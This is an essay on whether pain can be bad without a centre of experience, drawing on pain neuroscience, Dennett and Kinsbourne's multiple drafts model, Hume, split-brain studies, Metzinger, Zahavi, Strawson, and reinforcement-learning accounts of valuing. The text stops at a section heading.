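# Whether value can exist and be intuited without a centre of experience

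## The question and its parts

Value theory is the study of what is good or bad and what makes it so. One of its oldest answers is that some experiences are good or bad in themselves. On this view, pleasure is good, pain is bad, and much else matters only because it leads to one or the other. This seems to presuppose that somebody has the experience, but some philosophers deny that any place or part in a mind fills that role. If a mind is many processes with no centre, it is unclear what could make a pain bad, whom it would be bad for, and who could tell that it was bad.

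### A burned hand

A cook puts a hand on a hot stove. Nociceptors, nerve endings in the skin that respond to harmful stimuli, turn the heat into electrical signals that travel up the arm to the spinal cord. Some signals pass through a few cells there and out to the muscles, which jerk the hand back. Others continue to the brain.

The hot stove is a stock example in arguments over whether consciousness has any effects. *The causal efficacy of consciousness* (Ukachoke, 2026) uses a similar example, hot water spilling on a foot. Signals from the burn travel by one route through the thalamus, a relay in the brain, to areas of the cortex that process where the burn is, how strong it is and whether it stings or aches. Another route leads to the amygdala, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which generate the alarm and the aversion. On Ukachoke's account, the burn hurts only once the activity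 of these areas is integrated. The foot withdraws before the hurting begins or at the same time, so the hurting cannot start the withdrawal.

A burn that seems to hurt in an instant can hurt twice, because two sets of nerve fibres carry the signals at different speeds. In *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010) distinguished the two sets by heating volunteers' skin with a laser, which the volunteers stopped when they felt pain. One set carried signals at about 13 metres a second and the other at 0.8. Over a metre of arm, signals take less than a tenth of a second in the fast fibres and more than a second in the slow ones.

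The withdrawal does not need a brain. In *Fast-conducting mechanonociceptors uniquely engage reflexive and affective pain circuitry* (2025), the experimenters cut the spinal cords of mice, then used light to switch on nociceptors in the hind paws. The mice still pulled the paw away and shook it. *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes* (2023) reports withdrawal reflexes to laser heat in people with injured spinal cords, but some of the fifteen patients had only partial injuries, so the mice are stronger evidence.

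Apparently, no single place in the brain brings together everything involved in pain. Petre, Kragel and colleagues (2022), in *A multistudy analysis reveals that evoked pain intensity representation is distributed*, pooled brain scans of 376 people from 11 studies of heat pain and trained statistical models to predict from brain activity how much pain a person reported. They tested each of 486 brain regions alone. Fifty-one could predict pain, but none stood out, and the region that predicted it best changed with the people in the sample. Models that drew on several brain systems were 20% more accurate than models limited to any single region or network. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (2025) describes a similar test on a model that predicts how sensitive a person is to pain. Deleting any one brain area hardly weakened the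 model, but keeping only one area usually ruined it.

Segerdahl, Mezue and colleagues had found that only one small brain area tracked the intensity of a pain over nearly two hours. In *The dorsal posterior insula is not an island in pain* (2015), they gave that area a "fundamental role" but still called the search for a single pain region "redundant".

These studies show where a scanner can pick up information about pain, which may not be where the pain is felt, if it is felt anywhere in particular. They would also miss a centre too small or too fast for a scanner to detect. Ukachoke grants that nobody has yet determined which circuits turn processed signals into felt pain.

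### The terms

The reflex that pulls the hand back is a mechanism, an organised set of parts whose physical interactions produce a result, described without reference to purposes or feelings. The hurting is a phenomenal experience, a mental state that there is something it is like to be in. Pain researchers mark this difference with the terms "nociception" and "pain". *From nociception to pain perception, possible implications of astrocytes* (2022) describes nociception as the nervous system's handling of harmful stimuli, and pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind that accompanies actual or threatened damage to the body. Below the cut in their spinal cords, the mice had nociception but, on the usual view, no pain.

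Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state, and in pain it can be separated from the rest of the experience. Damage to the insula sometimes causes pain asymbolia, a condition in which people detect a harmful stimulus but do not find it unpleasant. Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex can make a pain less unpleasant without affecting the sensation, according to *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025). So anyone who thinks that a burn is bad because of how it feels still has to say which part of the feeling makes it bad.

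The cook's pain is good in one respect. People born unable to feel pain collect burns, wounds and fractures and, as Plaghki and colleagues note, have very short lives unless someone protects them. Pain therefore has instrumental value, the value a thing has because of what it leads to. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and the hurting seems intrinsically bad however useful it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea through a series of questions that can also be asked about the cook. Why is it good to hold the hand under cold water? It eases the pain. What is good about that? Eventually the only answer left is "it just is", and the thing being asked about is then intrinsically good.

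Philosophers use "intrinsic" differently. Some keep it for value that depends only on what a thing is like in itself, and call the value a thing has for its own sake "final". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) uses "intrinsic" for the latter and notes that such value may still depend on a thing's relations to other things. This wider usage matters for anyone who thinks that an experience is better when it is in touch with the world.

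Valuing means that a system treats something as good or bad, whether or not it is. A cook who throws out a pan because it was on the stove on a particular day treats the pan as bad, even though nothing is wrong with it.

Another distinction is between what is good for some being and what is good simpliciter, meaning good without reference to any being. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives the example of a villain in excellent health. It is consistent to say that his health is good for him but is not a good thing. The same distinction applies to badness. If the villain's hand is burned, the pain is bad for him, but some people will deny that it is bad simpliciter.

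One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. A hot stove can cause pain, but it does not ground the pain's badness. Kammerer observes in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* that the badness seems to be grounded in how the pain feels. Most philosophers think intrinsic value can have a ground, even though it does not derive from the value of anything else. On their view, a pain can be bad for its own sake and still be bad in virtue of some fact about it, such as that it is unpleasant.

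Finally, an intuition is a state in which something seems true or good without having been inferred. In Kammerer's example, Piotr wakes every night to an hour of the worst pain imaginable. He cannot move or speak while it lasts, and by morning it has left no trace in his memory or dispositions. Kammerer expects almost everyone to find this bad because of how Piotr feels. Nobody needs to work out the consequences to have this intuition, and the example removes most of them.

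### Five questions

Whether value can exist and be intuited without a centre of experience sounds like one question. It is at least five.

1. Does experience have a centre? A centre of experience would be a single place, part or self in a mind to which all its experience is present. The brain scans count against a place. They say much less about a self, which on some theories is not located anywhere.

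2. Can a mechanism produce valuing, and does valuing amount to value? The severed spinal cord of a mouse still drives the paw away from harm. Perhaps that is valuing of a very thin kind, and perhaps it is no more than a thermostat does with a cold room. But suppose it is valuing. The cook with the pan shows that a further step is needed before anything is actually bad.

3. Does value need an owner, a subject to whom the experience belongs? Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard both hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped the modern debate, was happy with good simpliciter and struggled to make sense of good for. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, surveys the attempts to show that one notion or the other is incoherent or superfluous, and judges that none has yet settled the matter.

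4. Can anyone know value by intuition? Moore's own method was to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would be good. He thought it absurd to prefer a world of pure pleasure to a world with slightly less pleasure that also contained knowledge, love and beauty. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is intrinsically good and only pain intrinsically bad, are committed to preferring it. Piotr is an easy case by comparison. When Kammerer asks about a world physically just like this one in which nobody has any phenomenal experience, he reports that his own intuitions are not particularly clear and that he expects readers to divide.

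5. Does "authentic" mark a real difference between experiences? The word has two senses. In the contact sense an experience is authentic if it is in touch with what it seems to be of, so a dream of burning a hand fails, however much it hurts. In the self sense it is authentic if it is truly the person's own, and a dread of stoves that a hypnotist had planted might fail that test. It is a separate matter whether failing either one makes an experience any better or worse.

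An answer to one part of the question does not settle the others. Someone can believe that there is no self, only a run of connected mental events, and still hold that the cook's pain is bad, because it hurts and hurting is bad wherever it occurs. Someone else can believe in a self and hold that nothing is good or bad. J. L. Mackie came close to this view. He argued that talk of good simpliciter is mistaken, though he did not reject goodness relative to somebody's ends. His argument does not rest on doubts about selves or consciousness. A person can also think that burns really are bad but distrust the intuition that they are, because natural selection would have made them seem bad whether or not they were. And a hedonist can grant that a dreamed pleasure is out of touch with reality and still count it at full value.

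One can deny that experience has a centre and still hold that it has an owner. When asked where a pain is, people tend to answer "in the muscle" or "in the brain". *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* (2025), which follows the philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett, treats this as a mistake about parts and wholes. On Bennett and Hacker's view, the whole human being is in pain, and no part of them has to be.

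Even so, people often treat the questions as one, probably because a short argument connects several of them. If experience has no centre, it has no owner. If it has no owner, it is not good or bad for anyone. If all value is value for someone, an experience that is good or bad for no one has no value, and the burn is not bad. Bennett and Hacker would reject the first step, and Moore would reject the last. The middle step looks safest, although *Value Theory* points out that people speak of what is good for a tan line, which has no experiences to own. Anyone who accepts every step must either find a centre or deny that pain is bad.

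### Where philosophers have located value

Theories of value differ on whether a cook's burn is bad, and why. Hedonists such as Epicurus, Bentham and Mill locate value in how experiences feel, so they think the burn is bad because it hurts. Others locate value in a subject's attitudes, so they think the burn is bad because the cook wants it to stop. On another view, value depends on the organisation of a living system, so heat is bad for any creature that must keep its own tissues intact to stay alive. Some philosophers add relations to the world, such as knowledge and friendship, so two cooks who feel exactly the same may not be equally well off. Some find value throughout nature, including in wildernesses and species that nobody is there to enjoy. Others deny that anything has value, so they think the burn isn't bad even though the cook is in pain and hates it.

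## What it means to say that experience has no centre

The short argument that the cook's burn is not bad began with the claim that experience has no centre. Philosophers can mean at least three things by this claim, and only one of them is that experience has no owner.

### Three claims

According to the location claim, no single place in the brain receives everything a person experiences. If this is true, nobody will find a single place in the brain where the cook's burn hurts, and there may be no exact moment when it starts to hurt.

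The ownership claim is that there is no further thing, besides the experiences themselves, that has them. On this view, some experiences are related closely enough for people to call them "the cook's", but a complete list of those experiences and the relations between them would not leave out an owner. Most people think, by contrast, that a pain needs somebody to have it, as a dent needs a surface.

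The perspective claim is about what experience is like. A burn normally seems to be happening to oneself, in one's own hand. The claim worth discussing is that some experience lacks this first-person perspective, and so would not seem to be anybody's. Hardly anyone thinks that all experience lacks it, because so much experience obviously seems to have it.

The location claim entails neither of the others. A photograph of a street has a point of view, the spot where the camera stood, but it comes from the arrangement of all the dots on the print and isn't contained in any one of them. In the same way, activity all over a brain could produce an experience of a stove in front of me and a hand that is mine. An owner doesn't need a place in the brain either, whether it is Bennett and Hacker's whole human being or a soul. Ruling out a point of view or an owner therefore takes a reason other than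 the layout of the brain.

Ownership and perspective can also occur without each other. A pain could seem to be somebody's even if nobody existed apart from the pain. A meditator who briefly loses all sense of being anyone may still own that experience, since it happened to her and not to the person next to her.

### No single location

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Marcel Kinsbourne made the best-known case for the location claim in *Time and the observer* (1992). They argued against a picture they called the Cartesian theatre. Descartes thought that signals from the senses met at the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain, where an immaterial mind inspected them. Most scientists have given up the immaterial mind, but Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that many still assume a place where everything comes together and becomes conscious.

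Their argument starts with fireworks. A spectator sees the flash before hearing the bang because light travels faster than sound. This explanation treats the spectator as a point, which works for distant fireworks but not for timing inside the brain. The brain takes longer to process sights than sounds, and for events about ten metres away this delay cancels out the light's earlier arrival. Researchers worked out that distance from how quickly people pressed a button. But the button is outside the brain, and to say when a person *experienced* the flash, one would have to choose a place inside the brain where its arrival counts as experience. If the flash reaches one area before the bang does, and the bang reaches another area first, the order of arrival doesn't determine which the person experienced first, unless one of the areas is special.

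A central observer would not explain much in any case. If it did all the seeing and hearing, we would still have to explain how it sees and hears, and the obvious explanation would put another observer inside it.

Dennett and Kinsbourne's main example is colour phi. When two spots light up in quick succession a short distance apart, people see a single spot that moves. Kolers and von Grünau tried this in 1976 with spots of different colours. When the first was red and the second green, people saw a red spot start moving and abruptly turn green about halfway across. But the brain could not have supplied the green, or even the direction of the movement, until the second spot had lit up.

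There seem to be two explanations, which Dennett and Kinsbourne named after two ways of falsifying history. The "Stalinesque" explanation is that the brain stages a false event, as in a show trial. It delays the experience until the second spot has registered, then inserts the movement, so the person really does see the spot move. The "Orwellian" explanation is that the brain rewrites the record afterwards. The person sees a red spot and then a green one, with nothing in between, but a false memory of movement immediately replaces the true one.

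Both versions fit the recordings of the person's brain and what she reports, because on both she sincerely remembers a moving spot. If she pressed a button promptly at the first flash, a defender of the Stalinesque version could reply that she pressed it unconsciously. The two versions differ only over whether the revision came before or after the moment the spots became conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne think there is no such moment, so they concluded that there is nothing left to disagree about.

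Dennett and Kinsbourne replaced the Cartesian theatre with a model they called multiple drafts. Different parts of the brain detect different features of a scene at different times, and once one part has detected a feature, no other part has to detect it again. The brain also doesn't have to represent events in the order in which they seem to happen. A commander in Calcutta who heard about the Battle of New Orleans before he heard about the peace treaty could tell from the dates on the letters that the treaty came first. The brain may do something similar with touch. In experiments by Geldard and Sherrick, a machine tapped people five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm. People felt the taps hop up the arm at even intervals, beginning with the second tap. When the machine tapped only the wrist, they felt all five taps there.

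Critics object that Dennett and Kinsbourne infer "there is no difference" from "nobody could tell the difference". Nobody can now find out how many hairs Napoleon had on the morning of Waterloo, but there was a number. Dennett and Kinsbourne can answer that a different number of hairs would have been a different fact about his head, whereas the two stories about colour phi agree on every event in the brain. That answer works only if none of those events is the onset of consciousness, which is what the critics doubt. So colour phi illustrates the location claim better than it proves it. The claim rests mostly on the earlier point that there is no more reason to place the onset of consciousness at one finish line in the brain than at another.

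Another objection is anatomical. *There is no place in the brain where it all comes together?* points out that several regions, including the basal ganglia and parts of the thalamus and brainstem, may well receive signals from all the senses. Its author put this to Dennett, who agreed that what mattered to him was function. A region where signals meet is a theatre in his sense only if the arrival of a signal there decides what a person experiences, and when. To refute him, somebody would have to find such a region.

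The Cogitate Consortium, a large collaboration of neuroscientists, has looked for the brain regions involved in seeing. Before anyone collected data, supporters of two rival theories agreed with neutral researchers on what would count against each theory. In global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely by a network that depends on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as an irreducible whole. Supporters of this theory expect to find the network mainly towards the back of the cortex.

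In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

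In the patients, statistical models could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy from activity at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy from the prefrontal cortex. Models could also easily read the direction a face was pointing from the back of the brain, but it was not detectable in the electrode recordings or MRI scans of the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theorists had also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed that pattern. The rival camp had predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture lasted. They did not, although only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas that this test depended on. That camp had also predicted that activity at the back would last as long as the picture, and it did at 25 of the 657 electrodes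 there.

The consortium declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later commentary, notes that neither central prediction was fully confirmed and that workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data.

The study is fairly narrow evidence about where experience happens. It counts against the idea that everything a person sees has to reach the prefrontal cortex, since people could plainly see which way a face was pointing. It doesn't show that experience happens at the back of the brain. The participants saw every picture clearly, so the researchers never compared seeing with not seeing, and they tested only vision. As with the pain scans, information in an area need not be experienced there. Neither theory requires a Cartesian theatre, since a workspace is a network and the "hot zone" of integrated information theory includes parts of three lobes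 of the brain. Supporters of either theory could also keep its mathematics and change their minds about the anatomy. Ferrante and colleagues had no recordings from single neurons, and more detailed evidence may come from animals. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

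Ruling out every candidate region would still leave the other two claims open. Dennett and Kinsbourne began their paper by granting that "wherever there is a conscious mind, there is a point of view." They denied only that the point of view has a precise position in the brain.

### No owner

The classic argument for the ownership claim is much older and comes from *Of personal identity*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume was arguing against philosophers who thought that we are always conscious of a self that stays the same all our lives. He held that every real idea comes from an impression, his word for a sensation or feeling, so the idea of a lifelong self would have to come from an impression that stayed the same for a lifetime. But pain and pleasure, grief and joy come and go, and no impression is constant. He concluded that we have no such idea.

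When Hume looked for a self, he found only perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure. "I never can catch myself at any time without ..." he wrote. He concluded that a person is "a bundle or collection of different perceptions". Some Buddhist philosophers had held a similar view many centuries earlier. Hume compared the mind to a theatre, but added that we have no notion of the place where the scenes appear.

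Hume still had to explain why the bundle seems to be one thing. He answered that memory supplies perceptions that resemble earlier ones, and that perceptions cause one another, so the imagination moves easily along the series and mistakes it for a single object. People make the same mistake about a ship whose planks the owner has gradually replaced. He thought the mind was most like a commonwealth, which still counts as the same one after its members and even its laws change.

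Hume's failure to find a self proves little on its own. If the self is whatever does the searching, it might never appear among the things it finds, just as an eye does not appear in its own field of view. His stronger argument is that each perception is distinct from all the others, so one can think of it separately, and it could exist separately with nothing to support it. On this view a twinge of pain could exist by itself. The step from being thought of separately to existing separately is doubtful, though, because one can think about a grin without thinking about a face, even though no grin exists without a face.

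In an appendix published the following year, Hume admitted that he was lost in a labyrinth. Scholars disagree about what had gone wrong. *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections* argues that he had come to think associations between perceptions were too weak to justify his own picture of the mind. Any bundle theorist has to explain what makes the cook's pain part of the cook's bundle and the waiter's alarm part of the waiter's. Causation alone can't explain this, because the cook's pain causes a scream that alarms the waiter, so the pain and the alarm are causally connected even though they belong to different bundles.

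Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, does without an owner in a different way, by comparing the self with the centre of gravity of a chair. A centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour, and it helps to explain why things fall over. Even if an engine's centre of gravity happened to follow exactly the same path as one iron atom in the crankshaft, it would be a mistake to think that it was that atom. Dennett thought that looking for the self in the brain is the same kind of mistake. A self is an abstraction that people use to make sense of what a human being does, much as they follow a character through a novel. He later insisted, in *Artifactual selves* (2016), that this does not make the self an illusion, any more than it makes the Equator one. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, thinks the comparison is good but that Dennett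 only partly exploited it, and that the self is a centre of psychological rather than narrative gravity.

Dennett argued that a character's author doesn't have to be a real self. He imagined a computer that isn't conscious but can write novels. It prints one that begins "Call me Gilbert." He then gave the machine wheels and a camera and supposed that the novel's plot matched the robot's adventures. If somebody hits the robot with a baseball bat, somebody hits Gilbert in the story.

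This example shows that a life story doesn't need a real self behind it. It doesn't settle whether a pain needs one, because Dennett stipulated that the machine has no experience. Dennett also thinks that some questions about selves have no answer, just as there is no fact about whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, because Conan Doyle never settled it. But whether the cook's hand hurt last Tuesday seems to have an answer, even if everybody has forgotten it. If so, there is more to being in pain than being the main character of a story.

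Evidence from divided brains bears on ownership more directly. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres joining the brain's two halves. In the classic experiments, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues flashed a picture to the left of where a patient was looking, so that only the right hemisphere received it. The patient said he had seen nothing, because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. But his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out the pictured object. *An information integration theory of consciousness* presents the usual interpretation that each hemisphere has its own private experience. On that theory, cutting the fibres turns one integrated network into two, which share only a little information through deeper parts of the brain.

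Others think that consciousness stays whole after split-brain surgery. *Visual integration across fixation* describes two experiments with one patient, who could no longer automatically integrate the two halves of the visual scene and did not notice, but could still integrate them deliberately. The experimenters concluded that the operation divides unconscious processing but leaves one conscious mind, which is a lot to conclude from one patient. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* adds that patients do not report a second personality, even when one hand grabs clothes that they don't want to wear. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a second subject in a hemisphere that cannot speak could hardly report its existence.

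*Hemispheric disparity theory* sets out the split-brain puzzle as three statements that cannot all be true: a person has one mind, the product of one integrated brain; the separated hemispheres have two separate experiences; and the experience of split-brain patients is largely unified. Sperry rejected the last, and those who think consciousness stays whole reject the second. One can also reject the first and hold that the unity of a mind is only apparent, even before surgery, as Gazzaniga did, and Dennett after him.

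Even Sperry's reading leaves two centres rather than none, so it does not establish the ownership claim. It does challenge the idea of an indivisible owner. Someone who believes in an indivisible soul would have to say which hemisphere has it, or explain how one soul could both see the picture and not see it.

An owner of experience need not be indivisible for life, or even last long. The British philosopher Galen Strawson agrees with Hume that nobody finds a self that persists through all experience. But he thinks that experience without an experiencer is impossible, because an experience must be like something for someone. It follows only that a subject exists while the experience does. Strawson calls this the thin subject. It lasts exactly as long as one unbroken stretch of experience, and a human life may contain an enormous number of them. If the cook's experience continues without a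 gap between the fast pain of a burn and the slow one, a single thin subject feels both.

Strawson ultimately identifies the thin subject with the experience itself, so it isn't something additional to the experience. This makes his view hard to refute and also hard to tell apart from Hume's. An experience without a subject would refute it, but he thinks the idea of one makes no sense, so no experiment will produce one. A defender of Hume can accept the thin subject and object that it is just a perception under another name. The view is more vulnerable in how it counts subjects. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right that there is often no exact moment at which an experience starts, the same is true of thin subjects. Strawson would then have to allow subjects with vague boundaries, which seems odd but not impossible.

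### No perspective

In *Being No One* (2003), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger tried to explain why there so clearly seems to be a lasting self if there isn't one. On his account, the brain builds a model of the whole organism, including the position of its body, its feelings and its thoughts. Such a model would be useful because an animal needs to keep track of itself in order to act. Metzinger calls the model transparent, meaning that people don't recognise it as a model, because they experience none of the processing that produces it. They therefore take themselves to be directly acquainted with a self, when there is only the model. A first-person perspective arises when the brain also models a relation between the modelled self and something else, such as a hot stove that the hand is touching.

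Bodily illusions fit this account. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and many people soon feel that the rubber hand is theirs. So the sense that a hand is one's own depends on a process that can go wrong. It doesn't follow that the person who has the illusion is also only a model.

If perspective depends on a model, experience might occur when the model is missing. Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, looked for signs of this among meditators, some of whom describe states of "pure awareness" in which they are aware only of being aware. Their working hypothesis was that such states can lack a first-person perspective and any sense of time, place, agency or personal history.

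Gamma and Metzinger put a questionnaire online in five languages in early 2020 and received 3,627 responses. Of the 2,466 people who answered the opening question, 91.5% said they had experienced pure awareness at least once. Each person then picked one such experience and answered 92 questions about it on a slider from 0 to 100. Gamma and Metzinger had enough answers from 1,403 people to look for groups of questions whose answers tended to vary together. They settled on twelve groups, which accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers.

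The most relevant group is "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness". People who described their experience as an emptiness or a void tended to report less of a sense of self, and to agree that the awareness seemed to know only itself while they themselves had nothing to do with it. These correlations were modest, and people whose sense of self was weaker but not absent would contribute to the same pattern.

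There are other reasons for caution. Metzinger sent the first invitations to committed meditators and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample is far from representative of the public. Many respondents may have been recalling experiences from years earlier. The questionnaire also included two almost identical questions about whether the experience was "radiant", and only about half of the respondents gave both answers within ten points of each other. Meditative traditions often teach that the self is an illusion, so some respondents may have described what they had learned to expect.

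The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi would raise a more basic objection. He thinks every experience has what he calls for-me-ness. Suppose the cook and the waiter look at the same stove. They may see exactly the same things, but the cook's seeing is present to the cook in a way that it isn't to the waiter. This is so even when the cook isn't thinking about himself. If an experience became present to him only when he reflected on it, that reflection would need a further reflection to make it present, and so on without end. Zahavi concludes that for-me-ness, which he also calls the minimal self, belongs to the experience from the start. It is the way experiences are present to someone, so Hume could never have found it by looking for another item among them.

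On this view, meditators who report no sense of self have lost a richer sense of self, such as the sense of being a particular person with a body and a past. Their remaining experience is still present to them, or they could not describe it afterwards. Zahavi similarly says that people with schizophrenia who report somebody else's thoughts in their heads are still aware of those thoughts from the inside, even though they disown them, and that this is why the thoughts are so disturbing.

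It is difficult to say what would count against Zahavi's view. The obvious candidate is an experience that was not present to anyone even while it occurred. But a person who described such an experience from memory would describe it as something she had lived through, and Zahavi would take this as evidence of for-me-ness. The meditators can reply that memory could add the "me" later, much as the brain in the Orwellian account adds a movement that nobody saw. The report would then not show what the experience was like at the time.

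Critics also suspect that for-me-ness is trivial. If it means only that the cook's experience occurs in the cook and not in the waiter, nobody denies it, and the same is true of the cook's digestion. Zahavi intends the more substantial claim that there is something it feels like for an experience to be mine, which the trivial point isn't enough to support. The argument about reflection supports this claim only if an experience has to be present to a subject, and people who report perspectiveless awareness deny that it does.

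### Who accepts what

All five philosophers can accept that experience has no single location in the brain. None of them believes in an owner that exists over and above experience, such as Bennett and Hacker's human being. They disagree mostly about perspective.

| | No single location | No owner over and above experience | Some experience has no first-person perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Accepts: we have no notion of such a place | Accepts | Does not discuss it |
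| Dennett | Accepts | Accepts, but keeps the self as a useful abstraction | Rejects: every conscious mind has a point of view |
| Metzinger | Accepts | Accepts: there is only a self-model | Accepts as a working hypothesis |
| Zahavi | Can accept | Accepts: the minimal self is a feature of experience | Rejects |
| Strawson | Can accept | Accepts, but holds that every experience has a subject, which is the experience itself | Rejects: every experience is for someone |

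## How mechanisms come to treat things as good or bad

A cook who has burned a hand on a stove is usually wary of stoves afterwards. If the brain has no central observer to judge the burn bad and warn the cook, many parts must produce this wariness together, without any of them understanding what "bad" means. Some theories of how they do this explain how animals learn and choose, while others try to explain what makes a burn unpleasant.

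### Learning from surprise

The simplest account comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards and punishments. The system keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation, and corrects the estimate when things turn out better or worse than expected. The correction depends on a number called the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the system was in, and s′ is the one it is in now. V(s) and V(s′) are its estimates of all the reward that will follow from each situation. The reward r, which the system received in moving from s to s′, is negative for a punishment. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error δ is positive when things went better than expected and negative when they went worse.

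Suppose an animal hears a bell and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, with no further reward expected, so r = 1 and V(s′) = 0. If γ is 0.9 and the animal's estimate for the bell was 0.4, then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. The system adds a fraction of this error to its old estimate. If that fraction, called the learning rate, is 0.5, V(s) rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Next time the error is only 0.3, and the estimate rises to 0.85. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is −0.85 and the estimate drops by half.

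Value also spreads to earlier cues. Suppose the bell's estimate is 0.7, and a light with an estimate of 0 comes on before it. No juice arrives when the bell rings, but the error is still 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the light gains value too. In the same way, a cook might come to dread the click of the ignition.

The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found a signal much like δ in monkeys. They recorded from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other neurons behave. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the monkeys got juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the cue, and their firing did not change when the juice arrived. If no juice came, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*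 (1997) that this is how a prediction error would behave.

Later experiments suggest that the dopamine causes the learning. A rat that already expects sugar after one signal learns little about a second signal that accompanies the first, because the sugar is no surprise. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons as the expected sugar arrived, and the rats did learn about the second signal. The match with δ is imperfect. Dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so their firing can't drop much in response to a bad surprise, and some of them respond to things that are merely new.

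The formula does not explain why juice counts as 1 and a burn as a negative number. In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes primary rewards and punishments, whose value natural selection has fixed, from secondary ones, whose value an animal learns. Food is a primary reward for a hungry animal, and damage to its tissues is a primary punishment. An animal can learn a secondary value from a single experience. A person who wakes up vomiting after eating chicken salad may develop an aversion to chicken that lasts for weeks, even if a virus caused the vomiting, and this aversion is a case of valuing.

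Reward learning uses a teaching signal that works without anything observing it. An ordinary thermostat has no such signal, because it compares the room's temperature with a fixed setting and doesn't learn. A thermostat that learned a household's habits could compute a prediction error, but hardly anyone would conclude that it found the cold unpleasant.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and his colleagues used rats to test whether dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical, as many scientists used to think. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. The experimenters used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the brain regions that matter most for reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but when sugar water was put in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. Mice with unusually high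 dopamine pursued sweet food more eagerly than other mice but did not lick their lips any more when they got it.

Berridge concluded that the brain has separate systems for "wanting" a reward and "liking" it. Dopamine mainly drives wanting, while liking depends more on the brain's own opioids in a few small areas. Injecting an opioid drug into one such area, about a cubic millimetre in size, made rats lick their lips more when they tasted sugar. Injecting the same drug into neighbouring tissue made them eat more but did not make them lick their lips more.

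Berridge puts both words in quotation marks because neither reaction has to be conscious. Rats still lick and gape after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from everything above it, so licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure.

Wanting also depends on more than stored estimates. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats to expect a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, which they hated, whenever a lever appeared. They then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in this new state. Under the simple formula, the lever's value should have stayed low until a squirt tasted good. The rats' brains must have combined what they had learned about the lever with the current state of their bodies.

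Drug addiction can separate wanting from liking in people. Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so that the sight of a syringe causes intense craving in someone who no longer enjoys the drug much. That person may sincerely believe that the drug is ruining their life, in which case their craving treats the drug as good while their judgement treats it as bad. If a central self did the valuing and the other systems only served it, we could decide whether the person values the drug by asking what that self valued. Without a central self, the best answer may be a list of what each system does.

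David Redish offered a different explanation in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). Food stops causing a prediction error once an animal fully expects it. But some drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain may register a positive prediction error however much it expected the drug. If every dose produces an error of at least 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5, the drug's estimated value rises by at least 0.1 per dose, without limit.

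This predicts that rats will always learn about a second signal that accompanies cocaine, because cocaine always seems better than expected. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007, and the rats learned little about the second signal, just as they would have with food. A runaway error is therefore at most part of the explanation.

### What valence could be

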